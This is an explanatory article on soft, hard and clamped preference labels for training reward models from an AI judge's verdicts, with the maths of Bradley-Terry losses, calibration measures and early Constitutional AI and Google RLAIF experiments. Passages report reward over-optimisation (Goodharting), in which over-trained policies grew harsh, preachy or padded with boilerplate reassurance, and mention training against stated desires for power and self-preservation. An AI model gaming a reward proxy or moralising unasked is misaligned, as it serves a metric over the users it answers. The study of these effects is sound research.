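# Soft, hard and clamped labels for training reward models on AI judgements

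## How does a model's comparison of two answers become a training label?

Soft, hard and clamped labels are three ways of recording a language model's judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers use these records to train other language models. The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the comparing. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF and the comparison of the three label types.

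One reason to train on comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Another is that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate.

### From two answers to a trained model

Developers start with the policy, a language model that already follows instructions and that they want to improve. They give it a prompt and sample two answers, which differ because sampling is random. They put both answers into a new prompt and ask a second language model, the judge, which answer is better. They convert the judge's reply into a number, the label, and repeat this for thousands of prompts.

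The labels then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single score. Finally, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The algorithm needs a reward model because it must have a score for every new answer, and the judge has only compared pairs from a fixed collection. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of another. The format of the labels matters because the policy learns about the judge's verdicts only through them.

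Developers usually add a restraint to the last step. Liu and colleagues write the policy's objective as

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \tau \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the one it started with, and τ sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty the policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Training that goes too far in this direction is over-optimisation. Note that the objective weighs reward against the penalty, so the size of the differences in reward matters as well as their direction.

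### Reading a label from the judge's token probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers can therefore end the judge's prompt where the verdict belongs and read the probabilities of the two tokens that stand for the answers, without the judge having to write anything. Bai and colleagues used a prompt containing the conversation, a principle (for instance, a question about which response is less harmful), the two answers under the options (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". Lee and colleagues ended their prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2".

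Software normally reports these probabilities as log-probabilities, which are their natural logarithms. Suppose the judge sees answer 1 as option A and answer 2 as option B, and the log-probabilities are −0.33 for "A" and −2.53 for "B". Exponentiating gives 0.72 and 0.08. These don't add up to 1 because the judge also assigns some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts, such as "Both" or a line break. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1, and gives answer 1 a probability of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Exponentiating and then dividing by the total is called the softmax.

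One reading is not enough, because the order of the answers can sway the judge. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaged the results. Continuing the example with invented numbers:

| Order in the prompt | Log-probability of "A" | Log-probability of "B" | Normalised probability that answer 1 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 is option A | −0.33 | −2.53 | 0.90 |
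| Answer 1 is option B | −1.71 | −0.56 | 0.76 |

The average is 0.83. The answers are the same in both orders, so the 0.14 difference between the two readings is entirely due to position. Averaging is a sensible correction. If a judge gave 0.9 to whichever answer came first, answer 1 would get 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average would be 0.5, which correctly reflects that the answers' content had no effect on the scores.

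A developer can also let the judge write a sentence such as "The first response is better" and extract the winner from it, but this gives no probability. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as the survey, it is now more common for the judge to explain its reasoning before it selects an answer. This tends to push the token probabilities towards 0 or 1, though there are remedies.

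### One judgement, three labels

The probability 0.83 can become a training label in three ways. A soft label uses it unchanged, so the target is 0.83 for answer 1 and therefore 0.17 for answer 2. A hard label records only the winner, so anything above 0.5 becomes 1 and anything below becomes 0. A clamped label moves any probability outside a fixed band to the band's nearest edge. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.83 becomes 0.6. The table adds three more judgements for contrast.

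| Judge's probability for answer 1 | Soft label | Hard label | Clamped label (0.4 to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.4 |

Hard labels erase the difference between a clear win and a near tie. This matters more when the judge's probabilities are averaged over both answer orders, because a near tie may then come from a judge that changed its pick when the answers were swapped. If the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the average is 0.55 and the hard label is still 1. Clamping leaves 0.55 unchanged, but it turns 0.83 and 0.97 into the same mild preference. A wider band, such as 0.2 to 0.8, would merge fewer cases.

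Hard labels are the norm for human comparisons. Lambert notes in the lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that annotators often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, yet almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An AI judge provides graded information without extra work, so discarding it is more of a deliberate choice.

### What the reward model does with the label

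A label describes a pair, while a reward model scores one answer at a time. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of both. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the formula becomes

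$$q = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that answer 1 wins, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0. For this reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses, a single reward score is not a probability.

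In practice the reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with a small one that produces a single number after the last token of the answer. In a fairly typical example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry objective for one pass over a set of human comparisons.

Training needs a measure of how far the prediction $q$ is from the label $p$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

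$$L = -\,p\,\log q \;-\; (1-p)\,\log(1-q)$$

With a hard label of 1, the second term vanishes, leaving $-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ is the winner's reward. Most papers, including *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), print the loss in this form. The loss rises increasingly steeply as the reward model gives more probability to the losing answer. It is 0.11 when the predicted probability for the winner is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, which is a confident mistake.

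When the target is between 0 and 1, the loss penalises predictions that are too high as well as those that are too low. With a soft label of 0.83, the loss is 0.48 for a prediction of 0.73 and 0.79 for a prediction of 0.99, and it reaches its minimum of 0.46 at 0.83. If the label for the same judgement is clamped to 0.6, a prediction of 0.73 is too high and training pushes it down, whereas the soft label would have pushed it up.

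The loss reaches its minimum of 0.46 when the prediction matches the label exactly, so this value doesn't indicate a bad fit. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the loss equals the KL divergence between label and prediction plus the entropy of the label, a constant that measures the label's own uncertainty. This entropy is zero for hard labels and positive for soft ones, and no reward model can get a loss below it. Raw loss values from runs with soft and hard labels are therefore not comparable.

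### When is a probability of 0.83 correct?

A soft label can also come from people. If 83 of 100 annotators prefer answer 1, the label of 0.83 is an observed share. The judge's 0.83, however, is a prediction, and the loss pulls the reward model towards it whether or not the prediction is good. Checking how good it is requires the concept of calibration.

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) states the formal condition that, for every $p$, the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence $p$ is $p$. For example, of 100 verdicts with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70 and 80 should be right. A judge is overconfident when its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than its accuracy justifies. Deciding whether a verdict is right requires an outside reference, which for preferences is usually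 a human verdict on the same pair.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a judge is well calibrated. To measure how well a judge agrees with people, Lee and colleagues round the soft label, so that 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 1 against 0, and then count matches. This gives a verdict at 0.51 the same credit as one at 0.99.

Two other measures do use the probabilities. For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances with weights for bin size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes it as

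$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

for $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1$ to $B_M$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Lower is better for both.

In this example, a judge picks the better answer in eight of ten comparisons. The table shows four sets of probabilities it might assign to its picks, with ECE computed over ten equal-width bins.

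| Probability attached to the picked answer | Correct picks | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on all ten | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 on all ten | 8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 on five (all correct), 0.6 on five (three correct) | 8 | 0 | 0.12 |

The judge is 80% accurate in every row. In the first row it is overconfident, with the same probabilities that hard labels would record. In the second it is underconfident by the same amount. Clamping to 0.6 has this effect on an 80%-accurate judge whenever its original probabilities are at or above the edge of the band. In the third row the judge is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't separate safe verdicts from doubtful ones. In the fourth it is also calibrated and its probabilities do separate them, which improves the Brier score but not ECE.

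*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE also depends on the number of bins and can be deceptively low when a model is uniformly confident and its accuracy is high. A judge that always assigns 1.0 and is right 97 times in 100 has an ECE of only 0.03, even though its probabilities don't indicate which three judgements are wrong.

The choice of bins can distort the ECE even more. If the last row of the table is reversed, the judge gets three of five verdicts right at confidence 1.0 and all five right at 0.6, so it is most confident where it is least reliable. The ECE is 0.40 with ten bins but zero with two, because all ten verdicts then fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. The Brier score is 0.28 in both cases.

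## What did the first experiments with AI preference labels find?

The comparison of soft, hard and clamped labels goes back to December 2022, when Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. In 2023, Google researchers compared AI labels with human ones. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They show where each label format came from and why its first users chose it.

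### How Anthropic produced its labels

The Anthropic team wrote its instructions about harm as a short list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the first, supervised phase of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that invite harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers using one of the principles. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This fine-tuned model was the starting policy for reinforcement learning and also wrote the pairs of answers that the judge compared. The reward model's training pairs were therefore close to what the policy would write, at least early in training.

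The team used 182,831 harmful prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the other 140,335. Each prompt supplied one AI-labelled comparison. For helpfulness, the team kept human labels, using 135,296 comparisons in which a crowdworker had picked the more helpful answer. The reward model was trained on both sets. AI-labelled comparisons made up about 57% of its data, and the choice between soft, hard and clamped labels affected only those comparisons.

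The judge was a pretrained language model, trained to continue text but not further trained as an assistant. The prompt began with a few completed comparisons to show it the pattern to follow. For each new comparison, the team drew one of 16 principles at random, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle made the reward model notably more robust than using the same one every time. Each label reflects the judge's verdict under a single principle, and any averaging over principles happened later, as the reward model learned from many comparisons.

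In a second set of runs, the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Pretrained models are not especially good at this, so the team switched to a helpful assistant it had trained with RLHF as the judge, and began the assistant's reply with "Let's think step-by-step". The largest policies had 52 billion parameters. All reinforcement learning runs used the same roughly 1.28 million prompts.

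### The three findings

| Judge | Label formats tried | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no chain of thought | Soft and hard | Soft labels gave "much better results" than hard labels |
| Helpful assistant, with chain of thought | Unclamped, clamped to 20–80%, clamped to 40–60% | Clamping to 20–80% slightly improved results, and 40–60% improved them further |

Bai and colleagues clamped the labels to 40–60% for their main results with chain of thought. They report that without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

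These runs used clamped labels because no useful soft label was available. A judge that has just argued for one answer nearly always assigns it a probability close to 1, and getting a graded probability would have required sampling several chains of thought for every comparison.

If almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping to 40–60% turns almost every label into 0.4 or 0.6, so the clamped labels contain the same information as hard labels. In that case, clamping must have helped by making the targets less extreme, which limits the reward gaps that the reward model learns, rather than by identifying close comparisons.

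### Does calibration explain the results?

Bai and colleagues suspected that soft labels beat hard ones simply because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They had expected good calibration because some of them had earlier found that language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also plotted the 52-billion-parameter judge's probabilities against its accuracy and described the fit as reasonable, but they gave no ECE or Brier score.

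A more serious limitation of the plot is that its questions came from an evaluation set, not the training pairs. The team had written the conversations in this set and ranked the answers itself. Models were already well over 90% accurate on an older batch of 221 comparisons, so the team added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Some of these compare an evasive reply with a harmless and helpful one, and the second is the intended choice.

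Every question in the evaluation set therefore had an intended winner. Each training pair, by contrast, consisted of two random samples from the same model, and in many pairs the two may have been about equally good. The team couldn't easily have checked the judge on these pairs, because the method was meant to avoid the need for human judgements of harm. Good calibration on the evaluation questions is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that training labels of 0.83 were right 83% of the time.

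Calibration also doesn't explain why clamping helped. The larger judges were right on well over 60% of the evaluation questions, and chain of thought improved them further. Unless the training pairs were much harder, labels of 0.6 greatly understated the judge's reliability. The narrow band understated it more than the wide one, yet worked better.

A simpler hypothesis could explain both results. Targets closer to 0.5 may lead to better behaviour whether or not they are calibrated. Soft labels are closer to 0.5 than hard ones, and clamped labels are closer than unclamped ones. One could test this by replacing every 1 in the pretrained judge's hard labels with 0.6 and every 0 with 0.4, then comparing the outcome with that of soft labels. If soft labels still led to better behaviour, the judge's graded confidence would explain the difference. Bai and colleagues report no such run, so their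 explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Harsh and boilerplate replies

The team also found that policies trained for too long with reinforcement learning became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy correctly answers that this is false and harmful, but then adds "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen if the user wants to talk more.

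Bai and colleagues regarded this as Goodharting, a form of over-optimisation named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attributed the harsh and boilerplate replies to over-training. Although they had also linked unclamped labels to extreme responses, they didn't say that any label format caused or prevented these replies.

Besides changing the labels, the team rewrote some of the principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers, which seemed to help as well. In one principle, for example, they told the judge to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Since they changed both the labels and the principles, an outside reader can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement in tone.

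### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence on label formats is weaker than its influence on later discussion might suggest. The paper gives it one paragraph in a list of strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to improve the responses, alongside rewriting the principles and using many of them. It reports no scores for the individual label formats and shows no sample answers from policies that differ only in their labels, so readers have to take the words "much better" and "slightly" on trust.

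The team could measure such differences by having crowdworkers talk to two models at a time and choose the better reply. Its main results used 10,274 of these comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 snapshots of the models. The team converted the choices into Elo scores, chess-style ratings in which a higher number means more expected wins. But the published scores for AI feedback cover only the soft-label runs without chain of thought and the runs with it that clamped labels to 40–60%.

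On these scores, the policy from the chain-of-thought runs seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy from the runs without chain-of-thought. This isn't a fair test of clamped against soft labels, because the chain-of-thought judge was also a different model and reasoned before answering. The study didn't compare soft and clamped labels on the same judgements.

Of the three findings, the advantage of soft over hard labels is the most credible. Both formats came from the same kind of judge without chain of thought, and the paper describes the difference as large, though we don't know its size in numbers. The findings on clamping are less certain, since an effect that looks slight to people reading samples could easily be noise. Clamping to 40–60% beat 20–80%, but it may not be the best possible band, as the paper mentions no others.

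It is also unclear how far these results apply to smaller models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied Anthropic's method to Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%, but the model also showed signs of collapse. The paper attributes this to small models' own answers being too poor to learn from. That is a problem with the training text, so changing the label format might not fix it.

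Anthropic continued to use soft labels for judges that don't reason first. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to discourage five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They again asked a pretrained judge to choose between two options and used its normalised probabilities as targets, citing the 2022 study for the procedure. This shows that soft labels had become the team's default, but adds no new evidence that they were better.

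### Google's comparison of AI and human feedback

The 2022 study left open whether AI labels could match human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google Research tested this with PaLM 2 models. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, and the policy and reward models were based on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For the summarisation task, they used an existing collection of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a human preference between them. They trained one reward model on the human preferences and another on the judge's labels for the same collection. They then used each reward model to train a policy, and compared both policies with a supervised baseline trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

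They repeated the experiment on dialogue. Human raters ranked the answers for helpfulness from best to worst without ties, as with the summaries. For harmlessness, the raters scored each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: win rate over the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summarisation: the same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
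| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences between AI and human feedback in the first and third rows are not statistically significant, and in a direct comparison on summarisation, raters preferred each policy half the time. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers, and their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

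Summaries from the two trained policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and raters often favour longer text. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction removed more than half of the margin above a 50% win rate for both policies, so AI and human feedback still performed about equally well. AI labels cost an estimated $0.06 per comparison, against $0.67 for human labels.

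Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they are easy to obtain and carry more information than hard ones. Soft labels do carry more information by definition, but it helps only if it is accurate. In their experiments, they varied the judge's size, its prompt and the number of reasoning samples, and they tried mixing AI labels with human ones. They did not train a reward model on hard versions of the same labels in any experiment, including those in the appendices.

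A test of the label format might well have found an effect on the policy. The labels from two prompts agreed with human preferences 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and raters preferred the policy trained on the second prompt's labels in 59% of direct comparisons. The authors warn against generalising from this one experiment, but it suggests that modest changes to the labels can visibly affect the policy.

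The study indirectly supports soft labels through its measurements of how often the order of the answers decided the verdict. When the two answers were swapped, the Large judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, the Small judge in 21% and the Extra-Small judge in 56%. Hard labels record these contradictory verdicts as full wins instead of toning them down as soft labels do.

It's less clear how soft the labels were otherwise. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, which in Anthropic's experiments had pushed the probabilities almost to 0 or 1. If PaLM 2 behaved the same way, most summarisation labels were practically hard, and most of the rest were close to 0.5 because the judge's verdict changed with the order of the summaries. The harmlessness labels came from a prompt without chain of thought, so they may have been softer. AI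 feedback did best on harmlessness, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence about the effect of soft labels.

A difference in label format also complicates the comparison with human feedback. The human labels were plain choices between two answers, while the AI labels were probabilities. If soft labels do have an advantage, that may explain some of the AI labels' success.

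## What reward does each kind of label teach?

A preference label determines how far apart the reward model should place the scores of two answers, not how good either answer is. This distance can be calculated from the loss when the label is between 0 and 1, but a label of exactly 0 or 1 gives no finite distance, so the size of the rewards then depends on other features of the training.

### The gap that minimises the loss

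In terms of the reward gap $d = r_1 - r_2$, the predicted probability is $\sigma(d)$ and the cross-entropy loss for a target $p$ is

$$L(d) = -\,p\,\ln \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The derivative of $\ln\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\ln(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$. Putting these in gives

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\,p\,\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

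The loss therefore has its minimum where $\sigma(d) = p$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d^{*} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a win, so the best gap is the logarithm of the odds. A label of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the best gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Label for answer 1 | Odds | Reward gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
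| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | infinite | no finite value |

Labels below 0.5 give the same gaps with a minus sign, so clamping to 40–60% limits the target gaps to between −0.41 and 0.41, and clamping to 20–80% limits them to between −1.39 and 1.39.

A small error in the judge's probability changes the reward gap most when that probability is near 0 or 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the gap, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40.

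The limits apply to each labelled pair, but the reward model can still learn larger gaps between other answers. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, and both labels are 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Gaps add up, so A scores 0.81 above C. If the data also contain a label of 0.6 for A against C, no set of scores can match all three labels. The best fit has gaps of 0.27 between neighbours and 0.54 between A and C, which is still above 0.41. Larger gaps can also arise without such chains. If the reward model learns that politeness and accuracy are worth 0.41 each, an answer with both scores 0.81 more than an answer with neither.

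A small gap is also ambiguous, because it may mean that everyone finds one answer slightly better or that people hold strong and opposite views. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can only express disagreement by shrinking the gap. Their alternative gives each answer an average reward and a variance. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so they add two coarse quality labels for each answer. A soft label of 0.55 teaches an ordinary reward model a gap of 0.20, whatever the reason for the doubt.

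### Why hard labels don't produce infinite rewards

With a label of 1, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have true rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B, but only one of A with C. A beats C with probability 0.73, so C wins that single comparison 27% of the time. The best-fitting rewards then put C infinitely far above A, and a policy trained on them would choose the wrong answer. When A wins, the ranking is right, but the gap is still infinite.

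In practice the gap stays finite, partly because it grows slowly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) covers linear models that can classify every training example correctly. Their weights grow without limit under the logistic loss. But according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023), this growth is only logarithmic in the number of training steps.

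If training adjusts the gap for a single pair directly, in small steps from 0, the gap $d$ after $t$ units of training satisfies $d + e^{d} - 1 = t$, so it grows roughly logarithmically. The predicted probability reaches 0.8 after about 4 units, 0.99 after about 103 and 0.999 after about 1,005. Each further 2.3 points of reward take roughly ten times as much training as the last. Since developers often make only one pass over the comparisons, most gaps never get very large. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reward model's loss on new data started to rise after the first pass.

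Regularisation also limits the gap by penalising extreme values, usually through the size of the model's weights. A penalty on the gap $d$ itself is easier to calculate. With a penalty of $0.005\,d^2$, the best gap for a label of 1 is about 3.4. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty the developer sets, not on anything in the judge's verdict.

Hard labels can teach graded rewards if they conflict often enough, because the conflict limits how large the reward gap becomes. Suppose that a reward model can't distinguish between 100 comparisons using the features it has learned. If 83 of them are labelled 1 and 17 are labelled 0, the average target is 0.83 and the gap settles at 1.59, as it would if all 100 had soft labels of 0.83.

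Zhu and colleagues propose softening the labels during training. After each pass, their method moves the labels towards the reward model's own predictions, so a rare comparison is unlikely to produce an extreme reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends label smoothing for a similar reason, having found that reward models may overfit to strong preferences.

### How strongly each label pushes

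The derivative $\sigma(d) - p$ also determines how fast the reward model learns. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so each comparison pushes the gap in proportion to $p - \sigma(d)$, the target minus the predicted probability. At the start of training the model has learned no preferences, so its gaps are close to 0 and it predicts about 0.5 for every pair. A hard label then pushes the gap with a strength of 0.5, and a label clamped at 0.6 with a strength of 0.1.

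| Current gap (predicted probability) | Push from label 1 | Push from label 0.83 | Push from label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 (0.6) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1.39 (0.8) | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| 4.60 (0.99) | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.39 |

The clamped label pushes the reward gap down once it exceeds 0.41, even though the judge preferred the higher-reward answer. The hard label never pushes the gap down, so the gap stays limited only if training ends in time.

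*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) lists the same two expressions, 1 minus the predicted probability and target minus the predicted probability, for methods that train the policy directly. It also notes that a label of 0.5 still has an effect. If the current gap is 1.39, such a label pushes it down with a strength of 0.3. This is usually desirable for a reward model, since a tie is evidence that neither answer deserves a higher score. Some methods instead use the label as a weight, so that ties have no effect.

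Despite the fivefold difference between 0.5 and 0.1, a reward model does not necessarily learn five times more slowly from clamped labels, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If every gradient in a dataset is five times smaller, this division cancels most of the difference. It cannot do so when a dataset mixes weak and strong labels.

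### Two ways to make a hard label

The usual hard label records the more likely answer. A developer could instead draw the label at random, so that a judgement of 0.83 becomes 1 with probability 0.83 and 0 with probability 0.17. Both methods produce only ones and zeros, but they teach the reward model different rewards.

A drawn label has the same effect as a soft label on average. For a soft label of 0.83 and a gap of 0, the drawn label pushes the gap up by 0.5 in 83% of cases and down by 0.5 in the other 17%. The average push is 0.33, the same as from the soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that the expected gradients agree for any number of classes and at any stage of training. It also calculates the variance that the draw adds. For two answers and a soft label of $p$, the added variance in the push on the gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for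 a tie, 0.14 for a label of 0.83 and zero for a label of 1.

*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves that training on the true probabilities gives a less variable estimate of the expected loss than training on labels drawn from them, so a model should learn more from the same number of examples. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) contains a related theorem for graded preference labels. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) studies generalised linear models, which include a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, soft and drawn labels lead to the same solution, but soft labels reach it with less random error. This advantage grows with the variance of the labels and almost disappears when the labels are nearly deterministic.

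When judges reason before they answer, nearly all of their probabilities may be close to 0 or 1. A soft label and a drawn label are then almost always nearly equal, so soft labels remove hardly any noise. All these results assume that the soft labels are the true probabilities, or the best estimates that the available data allow.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the formats on 10,000 small photographs that many people had each sorted into one of ten categories. They trained an image classifier on 80% of the photographs for 200 passes and tested it on the rest. The loss in the table measures how well the classifier predicted the distribution of people's votes.

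| Training labels | Loss on new images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (share of votes) | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Drawn anew for each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 |
| Most common vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 |

The small differences between soft and drawn labels are not statistically significant. Recording the most common vote barely reduced accuracy but made the predicted probabilities much worse. If reward models behave similarly, a test that only counts correctly ranked pairs will miss most of the harm.

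The equivalence depends on drawing a new label each time a comparison is used. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669, because the classifier had time to memorise the random noise in the labels. A reward model that is trained on each comparison only once has less opportunity to do this, but it can still go wrong where similar comparisons are rare, as in the example with A and C.

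Even in this experiment, the classifier did slightly better with drawn labels than with soft ones when the labels came from only five votes per image, with a loss of 0.560 against 0.586. A share based on five votes is a rough estimate, so fitting it exactly may be a mistake. However, this comparison used only five training runs per method, and classifying images is quite different from judging answers.

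### What the likelier answer leaves out

Hard labels that record the more likely answer add no random noise, but they change the reward gap that the model is trained towards. Judgements of 0.55 and 0.99 should lead to reward gaps of 0.20 and 4.60. Hard labelling turns both into 1, which no finite gap can match exactly.

Suppose a judge compares a short answer with a long one in 1,000 similar cases and each time gives the short answer a 0.55 probability of being better. If each label is drawn at random with that probability, about 550 labels will be 1 and 450 will be 0, and the reward model will learn a gap of about 0.20 between the two answers' rewards. If the developer instead records the likelier answer, all 1,000 labels will be 1. The reward model will then learn an overwhelming preference for brevity from the judge's slight but consistent one, and the gap will grow for as long as training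 continues.

The reward model can recover some of the lost information when the judge's probabilities vary across similar comparisons. If they range from 0.3 to 0.8, those below 0.5 become zeros, which limits the reward gap. The reward then reflects how often the judge favours an answer, but not how strongly.

*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) describes the same problem for human votes. A model trained on every individual vote learns the right probabilities, while a model trained on majority votes learns roughly how likely the majority is to be correct. Taking the majority of $m$ votes per example also discards information, which reduces the data's value by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, or 10 with 100 people per example. Fang and colleagues still describe majority labels as the standard approach for reward models. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this is an unnecessary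 mismatch, because reward models already output probabilities and could learn from the full distribution of votes.

### The judge as an imperfect teacher

Research on knowledge distillation is useful here because it covers how errors in a teacher's soft labels affect the student model trained on them. The judge corresponds to the teacher and the reward model to the student.

Soft labels for comparisons of two answers lack part of the usual benefit of distillation. An image classifier's probabilities show which wrong categories resemble the right one, for instance that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. A comparison of two answers has only one alternative, so the soft label adds only the judge's confidence. If that confidence is wrong, soft labels have little advantage over hard ones.

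Menon and colleagues derive an upper bound on the student's error that has two parts: the variability of the loss, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, and the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, which more examples from the same teacher cannot reduce. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.97 to verdicts that are right 83% of the time, its soft labels teach a reward gap of 3.48 when 1.59 would be correct. Doubling the number of AI labels would only make the reward model fit the wrong value more precisely. Hard labels drawn from the same probabilities wouldn't help either, because their average would still be 0.97.

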